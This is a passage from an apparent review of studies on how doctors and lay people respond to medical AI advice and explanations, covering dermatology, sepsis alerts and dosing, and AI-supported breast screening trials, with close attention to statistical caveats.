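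The eye tracking recorded fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one point. Without explanations, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists who disagreed with the AI examined the screen more closely, whereas the physicians who saw boxes on chest X-rays spent almost the same time on right and wrong advice. In the cases where the AI was wrong, however, Chanda and colleagues found no significant difference in fixations with and without explanations, so there is no sign that explanations prompted extra scrutiny of the AI's mistakes.

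### Four displays for people without medical training

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin with one of four randomly assigned displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short text by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the AI's prediction and told it to list visible reasons for it. GPT-4V therefore wrote in support of wrong predictions as well as right ones, and its text did not describe how the AI had reached its prediction.

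The lay people had to tell melanomas from nevi in 12 images, 10 of which the AI classified correctly. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed when they had the AI's help.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

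Across the four displays, the more a display helped when the AI was right, the more harm it did when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published version, gives matching figures for the text's benefit and harm, about 13 and 21 percent. Compared with the prediction alone, the text significantly widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice, but neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was significant separately. The differences for heat maps and similar images were even smaller.

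The text would be the best of the four displays by average accuracy, but it was the worst as a safeguard. It added 4.8 points to the prediction's effect when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when the AI was wrong, so it raises average accuracy over the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58 percent of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). Most of the improvement with AI help came from nevi, where accuracy rose by 11 points across all displays. Accuracy barely changed on melanomas, which are more dangerous to miss.

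Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely described signs that were absent from the image. More often it cited criteria that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and the text mentioned that the mole's two halves did not match. A lay person could see the asymmetry without knowing that benign moles can be asymmetrical too. When the AI was right, even text that dermatologists had rated as poor helped lay people more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images did. This suggests that lay people were not judging the quality of the reasons.

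### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph without any patient history and typed the three diagnoses they thought most likely, in order. The images covered 34 conditions, and the AI diagnosed about 79 percent of the images correctly. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 percent of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the language-model text (17.7 points). Gains with heat maps and similar images were in between.

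*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report by Zewe, states that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. The averages were in that order, but the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and the text was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The 95 percent interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for the text to a 4.4-point advantage. The experiment therefore does not establish that explanations worsened physicians' diagnoses, but it also gives no reason to think the text improved them.

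The report also says that clinicians caught the AI's errors. The evidence is that wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays, which the researchers call resilience. But the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5 percent, so it could fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay people started at about 70 percent. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also count as unchanged. To show that physicians resisted bad advice, the researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer. If physicians had caught errors in a way that helps patients, they would have made more correct diagnoses in those cases, but the researchers found no significant increase.

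The physicians also made surprisingly little use of the AI's correct advice. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33 percent of the time. Even if all of those correct answers came from cases where the AI was right, they ranked the right diagnosis first in only about 42 percent of such cases (33 ÷ 79). They often listed it second or third, since one of their three diagnoses was correct about 60 percent of the time. Some of their apparent resilience may therefore be a general reluctance to rank the AI's answer first.

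The medical students are a better comparison than the lay people because they did the same task as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is some evidence that training protects people from bad advice and that the contrast between physicians and lay people is not entirely due to the harder task.

The text's one advantage for physicians was that their confidence matched their accuracy better. The correlation was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, while the other displays made the match worse. This could protect patients if unsure physicians refer them to a dermatologist or order a biopsy. Xu and colleagues asked participants about referral, but their main results do not show whether better-matched confidence led to better referrals.

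### Who answers first, and who defers

Half of the participants in each group answered before seeing the AI's output and could then revise their answer. The others saw the AI's output from the start, then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, with an estimated gap of 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for physicians.

The preprint's summary nevertheless said that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong. The published abstract says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias." The evidence for anchoring is the share of participants the researchers classed as deferential, meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right. Seeing the AI first raised this share by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people, but the increase was not significant after adjustment for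 their other characteristics. Among physicians who received the text, the share rose by 19 points. The study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of display and order, or about 19 in each, so this increase represents three or four people.

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This precaution is reasonable, but it also made the veterinary radiologists reject more correct suggestions, and the primary care physicians were already failing to put most correct suggestions first.

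Deferential participants had also been less accurate without help. Among lay people, they scored 65.8 percent unaided, compared with 72.5 percent for the rest. The researchers conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. A plausible reason is that someone who knows little about skin disease has little to check the AI against and may sensibly follow a system that is usually right.

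However, the definition exaggerates the link. Each lay person saw only two images on which the AI was wrong, and anyone who misjudged both counted as deferential. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed at random would misjudge both 25 percent of the time, and someone who ignored it and was right on 90 percent of images would do so 1 percent of the time. The problem is worse for physicians. At their unaided accuracy, roughly three-quarters would count as deferential even if they never looked at the AI's answer. Because the measure partly reflects weak diagnostic skill, it would show weaker participants as more deferential even if everyone followed the AI equally often.

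### Why the two sets of results differ

The dermatologists in the German studies chose between two diagnoses they deal with regularly. They could look for a named criterion inside an outlined area of the image and compare it with lesions they had seen. Primary care physicians had to choose among dozens of diseases, and the text they were given explained a single answer without marking anything on the image or comparing that answer with the alternatives. If they rejected the AI's answer, they also had many alternatives left, while the dermatologists had only one.

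The German network could explain its diagnoses only with dermatologist-approved criteria that it detected in the image, whereas GPT-4V was instructed to justify whatever answer it was given. A network that detects few melanoma criteria can at least indicate that the evidence is weak, although clinicians in the 2024 study did not trust the network less when it detected few criteria.

The studies' designs may also explain some of the difference. Each dermatologist used the AI both with and without explanations, which makes small effects easier to detect but lets practice influence the result. Xu and colleagues avoided that problem by assigning each person to a single display, but their groups of physicians were too small to detect a gain of two or three points.

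The German results are mixed on whether explanations help experts and mislead beginners. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely used a dermatoscope did worse with explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. In the 2025 study, the benefit was unrelated to years of experience. The researchers point out that years in the profession are not the same as regular use of a dermatoscope. Knowing the particular criteria in an explanation may therefore matter more than seniority.

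Both research groups used AI that was more accurate than the people it advised, which will not always be true in practice. HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a 2026 comparison on 1,117 cases chosen to represent everyday practice, in which physicians at every level of expertise outperformed an early type of neural network. Agreeing more closely with a system like that could lower doctors' average accuracy.

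## Sepsis treatment advice and sepsis alerts

No test can show how much fluid a patient with sepsis should have received, whereas a biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma. Sepsis affects up to 50 million people a year and kills about a fifth of them. It is hard to recognise because its signs, such as a fast pulse and low blood pressure, also occur in many other conditions.

Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics and support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues explain in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) why the doses of fluid and vasopressors are hard to choose. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and patients with heart failure or kidney injury tolerate less of both. Research shows that some strategies save more lives on average,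 but a doctor cannot know which is best for a particular patient.

This makes it hard to tell when an AI's dose is wrong. Developers want the software to improve on usual care, so it has to disagree with doctors sometimes. A surprising dose could therefore be either a mistake or an improvement. Sivaraman and colleagues report that no hospital has adopted such a system. Hospitals widely use sepsis alerts, which only estimate whether a patient has sepsis or will soon develop it.

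### Doses with and without an explanation

A team at Imperial College London developed the AI Clinician, which recommends hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor. They trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. The software assigns each patient to one of 750 groups of patients with similar measurements and recommends doses for that group.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses for written cases. For some patients, they saw only the medical record. For others, they also saw what doctors had given similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with the five features that most influenced them. The table shows how much each addition changed the average dose compared with the record alone.

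| Added to the record | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with features | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice had a statistically significant effect on how doctors prescribed both drugs, but adding the features made almost no difference. Doctors spent an average of 79 seconds on a case when they saw the AI's doses and 83 seconds when the features were also shown, so they probably did not study the features for long.

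The doctors also rated the explanations' usefulness low, at about 2 out of 5. Those who found the explanations more useful followed the explained advice no more closely than the others, so a hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey could misjudge how an explanation affects prescribing.

This explanation was weak because the software ranked features by how close the patient's values were to the group's average, which showed why the patient belonged to the group but not why the group should get that dose. Some doctors said the features made little physiological sense. The experiment separated the effect of the features from that of the advice, but it had no correct doses to compare against, so it could not show whether the features helped doctors when the AI was wrong.

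### Where doctors looked when the advice was unsafe

The Imperial team's next study included recommended doses that most specialists would consider dangerous. Doctors entered a simulated intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed doses for the next hour before a large screen showed the AI's recommendation. The researchers had made up the recommendations, four of which were safe and two unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

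The screen also showed four explanations: the five most important features, the three most influential training cases, the predicted effect on the risk of death, and a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye movements they could record.

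The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but this difference was not statistically significant. With so few doctors, the study could easily have missed a real increase. As in the 2023 experiment, ratings were a poor guide to behaviour, because doctors did not look more at the explanations they rated more useful.

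The study also could not test whether reading the explanations would have helped, because the researchers used the same explanations for each patient's safe and unsafe doses. The explanations therefore contained no clue specific to the unsafe advice. The results show only that doctors who saw a dangerous dose did not clearly turn to the explanations to investigate it. They also did not look at the chart or the monitor significantly more.

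### Colleagues as a further check

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which researchers asked all 38 doctors whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe doses and 29 percent of the safe ones.

The paper's summary gives a higher figure of 92 percent for clinicians who rejected unsafe advice. This includes doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior colleague would probably have rejected the dose, but no senior doctor took part in the simulation. Even on that assumption, about 6 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would not have been stopped.

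Asking for help still looks like a useful safeguard. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40 percent of cases before seeing the AI's advice, and in 57 percent after seeing an unsafe dose. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70 percent compared with 28 percent). Partly as a result, juniors stopped or referred 94 percent of unsafe doses, about the same as seniors (91 percent). This safeguard depends on a senior colleague being available, and there may not be one at night.

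Colleagues can also make things worse. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse, following a script, tried three times to change the doctor's mind about stopping the AI. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, gave in and accepted an unsafe dose they had at first stopped. Because the nurse's part was scripted, the experiment could not measure how often a real nurse who knew the patient would catch a dangerous dose that the doctor had missed.

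These doctors caught many more errors than the physicians who read chest X-rays with wrong advice. One likely reason is that they had already written down their own doses, so an extreme recommendation stood out. The researchers deliberately chose extreme doses, which they acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. All the doctors saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped them catch errors.

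In addition, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only 1 in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe doses for every unsafe one (28.7 ÷ 0.83). That might do little harm if the doctors' own doses were just as good, but it would cancel some of the benefit of an AI that chose better doses than they did.

### An alert that clinicians confirm or dismiss

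The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors hospital patients' records for signs of sepsis. When it detects a high risk, an icon appears beside the patient's name. The clinician can open a page that lists the measurements the model used, with stars beside the most important ones. To decide which measurements get stars, the software replaces each value with the population average and measures how much the predicted risk changes. After opening the page, the clinician can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it.

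*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals and caught 82 percent of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered a judgement on 89 percent of the alerts. The table compares those judgements with a later, automated review of the patients' records.

| Later review | Alerts judged | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician did not confirm |
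|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 7,621 | 5,388 (71%) | 2,233 (29%) |
| No sepsis | 20,622 | 5,256 (25%) | 15,366 (75%) |

Clinicians confirmed about 71 percent of the true alerts (r in the earlier formula) and rejected about 75 percent of the false ones (w). Only 27 percent of all alerts were for patients with sepsis, compared with 51 percent of the alerts that clinicians confirmed. The clinicians therefore filtered out false alerts effectively, but they also rejected more than a quarter of the true ones.

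These figures probably overstate the clinicians' accuracy somewhat. The later review identified sepsis partly from orders that suggested a suspected infection. A doctor who confirmed an alert was more likely to place such orders, so the review's result was more likely to match the doctor's judgment. The stars were also available for every alert, so the figures cannot show whether clinicians would have judged the alerts differently without them.

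### Why prompt responders are not a fair comparison

A 2022 study followed 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and how their illness appeared, those whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 percent. They also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

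*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on clinical AI, calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned patients to receive a prompt response or a late one. The groups depended on how clinicians responded, which varied with the patient. The Johns Hopkins team found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert when the patient lacked typical signs of sepsis or was severely ill in other ways, and during evening and night shifts.

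An invented example shows how this could create the appearance of a benefit that does not exist. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10 percent of them die, while another 1,000 have sepsis that is hard to recognise and 20 percent die. Suppose also that a prompt response has no effect on deaths. If clinicians promptly confirm 80 percent of the obvious cases and 40 percent of the others, the death rate is 13.3 percent in the prompt group (160 of 1,200) and 4.2 percentage points higher, at 17.5 percent, in the late group (140 of 800).

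Statistical adjustment can remove such a difference only if the records include what made some cases harder, and they may not include how a patient looked to the doctor or how busy the ward was. A benefit is still plausible, because early antibiotics are associated with fewer deaths and patients with promptly confirmed alerts received them sooner. But the study did not compare patients monitored by TREWS with patients who were not, so it cannot show how many lives the system saved. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers are entitled to income from the company that licenses TREWS.

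### What clinicians relied on instead of the stars

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals after at least six months of TREWS use. The clinicians described TREWS as a partner or a "second pair of eyes" that drew attention to a patient and left the diagnosis to them. Most could not say how it differed from the hospital's older alert, which used fixed rules, and some wrongly thought TREWS also checked measurements against set limits.

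This did not worry the clinicians. They did not think that understanding the model's reasoning for a particular patient would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features such as the stars. They trusted the system because they had seen it work, because colleagues recommended it, or because they knew how the developers had tested it. One emergency physician said that the system "can't help you with what it can't see." When an alert appeared, the clinicians checked it by examining the patient.

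After feedback from clinicians, the developers had made this kind of checking easier by programming TREWS to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so that doctors had something to verify. The drawback is that waiting leaves less time for treatment. When asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned clinical trials, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

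Several clinicians worried about over-reliance, and one said that many people would "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do". The interviews cover one hospital where staff had accepted the system unusually well, and they record what clinicians believed about their own behaviour. Still, they suggest that in a busy hospital, the patient can be a more useful source of evidence than the system's explanation.

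### The Epic model's missed cases and false alerts

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. At the alert setting the researchers tested, it missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays.

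Epic responded that a higher threshold would reduce false alerts, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which do not give a clinically meaningful time of onset.

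The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting their suspicion. The commentary on clinical AI reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87 percent of the time, but only 53 percent when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The pneumothorax detectors that relied on chest drains had a similar problem. A list of features could have exposed the problem in an audit, and at the bedside it might have shown doctors that an alert was based on their own prescription.

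Frequent false alerts lead to alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so few alerts matter. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the same commentary.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that uses boosted trees and that hospitals can adjust using their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians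 had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, so it depends much less on their suspicion.

The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60 percent of cases. The next table uses their results to estimate what would happen in 1,000 visits.

| Health system | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | Patients with a false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
| Oregon | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 |
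| Emory | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 |
| MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 |

The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot make reliable predictions for them. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

Clinicians see more false alerts than the table suggests, because the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

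Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area and found that its results depended heavily on whether they evaluated it by patient or by prediction. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were about 6 false alerts for every true one. When they judged predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, perhaps partly because their hospitals had adjusted the model to local patients and the Boston hospitals had not.

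Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a period to reduce the number of alerts. But Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, little better than guessing. They suggest that an early false alert can silence a later alert that would have come just before sepsis began.

Reading explanations would add to nurses' work. With 24 false alerts for every true one, a nurse who spent 30 seconds on each explanation would spend more than 12 minutes reading for each real case.

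### Trials of sepsis alerts

Few studies have measured whether sepsis alerts help patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of 11 studies in emergency care, found that only 3 measured anything beyond diagnostic accuracy. In one of these, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68 percent of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine learning alert, compared with about 60 percent under standard care.

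Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER, a sepsis alert for nurses, at two emergency departments in San Diego. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, the in-hospital death rate after the alert was introduced was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected without it. A before-and-after study cannot fully separate the alert's effect from those of other changes in care over the same period.

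The strongest evidence that an alert saves lives comes from a system without machine learning. The SCREEN trial tested a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. According to Critical Care Reviews, wards at five hospitals switched from hidden to visible alerts in a randomised order. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible. Anyone can see why such a rule has raised an alert, but the trial did not test whether understanding the alert contributed to the benefit.

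Another randomised trial, SEPTIC, also uses a simple rule and is designed to enrol 25,668 emergency patients. According to Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, it has separate alerts for nurses and prescribing clinicians. Comparing its four groups should help to show which team members need to receive an alert.

None of these evaluations isolates the effect of showing features. A 2026 study by Sivaraman and colleagues came closer. In it, 25 physicians thought aloud while using several kinds of AI information on difficult sepsis cases. The information sometimes led them to consider alternatives or resolve contradictions, and they valued it most when it added to what they already knew. The researchers studied how the physicians reasoned but did not test whether the information helped them reject bad advice.

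A hospital group that already uses an alert like TREWS could test this by showing the starred features for a random half of its alerts. With 7,621 true alerts judged in two years, as at Johns Hopkins, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 3 percentage points in how often clinicians dismiss true alerts. Because there are more false alerts than true ones, the trial could measure even more precisely whether the stars help clinicians recognise false alerts.

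## Dividing cases between AI and clinicians in breast screening and respiratory failure

Feature lists, heat maps and sepsis alerts rely on the clinician to notice when the AI is wrong. A hospital can also protect patients by changing how it divides work between the AI and clinicians, for example by giving risky cases more human attention or hiding the AI's output where it is likely to mislead. Breast screening has the best evidence on this, because programmes examine enough women for researchers to count the cancers that screening missed.

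### Why two people read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every screening mammogram. The radiologists can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. Many countries are short of radiologists to do these second readings.

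Two readers still miss some cancers. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result but before the next appointment, generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. In earlier studies, 20 to 30 percent of them had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. If cutting back on second readings caused a programme to miss more cancers, its interval cancers should increase.

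### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could select which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (7.2 percent of the total). The radiologists could see the score while they read. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to turn the marks on only after examining the image without them. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The marks showed where to look but not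 why, so the arrangement relied very little on explanations.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports cancer detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports interval cancers.

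| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than the control group, an increase of 29 percent, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. It did so without most second readings, although at the rate in the meta-analysis, dropping all of them would have left about 23 cancers undetected among 53,043 women.

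The rate of interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent, so AI-supported screening met their criterion for non-inferiority. The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although The Lancet's press text, published by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), says it did.

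The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Two randomly chosen groups of nearly equal size should develop about the same number of cancers. Chance may explain part of the gap. AI may also have helped doctors find some cancers earlier, with similar ones in the control group still to be found at a later screening. Other extra cancers might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues point out that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. Results from the next screening round should help show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

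### Using the readers' bias on purpose

The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the risk scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias". They wanted the radiologists to be less inclined to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones. Other studies treat this readiness to be swayed by a machine as a danger.

A low score helps if it is right, but when the AI gives one to a woman with cancer, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, the score suggests there is little to find, and the AI adds no marks if the score is below 8. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software that show such cases occur, with only 45 percent of interval cancers having received a score of 10. The interval cancer result is therefore the best evidence that single reading did not cause many more of these cancers to be missed.

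Despite their instructions, the radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of the women the AI placed in the highest-risk group. Hernström and colleagues credit this willingness to dismiss the AI's findings with keeping false positives low.

MASAI tested the scores, the single reading and the marks as one package, so the contribution of each is unknown. The trial also used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in a single country, and most of its radiologists were experienced. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* instead tested an AI as a replacement for the first reader. This AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did. After weighting to resemble a normal screening population, the estimated recall rate was 20.8 percent when the AI read first and 16.8 percent when a person did. Good results from using AI to guide where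 people look do not carry over to every way of using it.

### The German PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a larger study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software tagged 57 percent of the mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, a "safety net" alert appeared only if a radiologist judged the mammogram unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software gave no output for the remaining mammograms.

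Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal.

After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3. These results are similar to MASAI's, but the evidence is weaker because the radiologists chose when to use the AI and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for examining suspicious images. The group read without AI therefore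 contained more of the difficult cases.

The researchers had to change their planned analysis to deal with this. For each mammogram, they estimated how likely its readers were to use the AI software, given whether it had a normal tag. They then gave the most weight to mammograms that could easily have ended up in either group. The adjustment made a great difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
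|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It may well be correct, since the result held under several other methods of analysis. But it can account only for measured differences, while MASAI's random assignment also balanced unmeasured ones.

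PRAIM also has no data on interval cancers yet, so it cannot show how many cancers the AI and the radiologists both missed. More than half of the gain in detection was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and that in some women would never spread.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Neither study shows how well radiologists read the mammograms that the AI got wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists and an invented AI. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The AI suggested the correct category for the first 10 mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

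| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. Experience made a difference only when the AI was wrong, and even the very experienced radiologists then gave the wrong rating more often than not. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The AI's display included a heat map, which evidently was not enough to prevent these errors.

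The size of the effect should be interpreted with some caution. The figures compare ratings made after right and wrong AI suggestions, so they do not show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without AI. Ratings that were one category off also counted as wrong, even when the difference would have mattered little to the woman's care. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated and had a high error rate.

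In a later experiment, *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recruited 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged the same mammograms twice, first alone and about six weeks later with a commercial AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which reports on the full study published in July 2026, the test included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers typically found 71 percent of these alone but only 39 percent with the AI. They also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with the AI.

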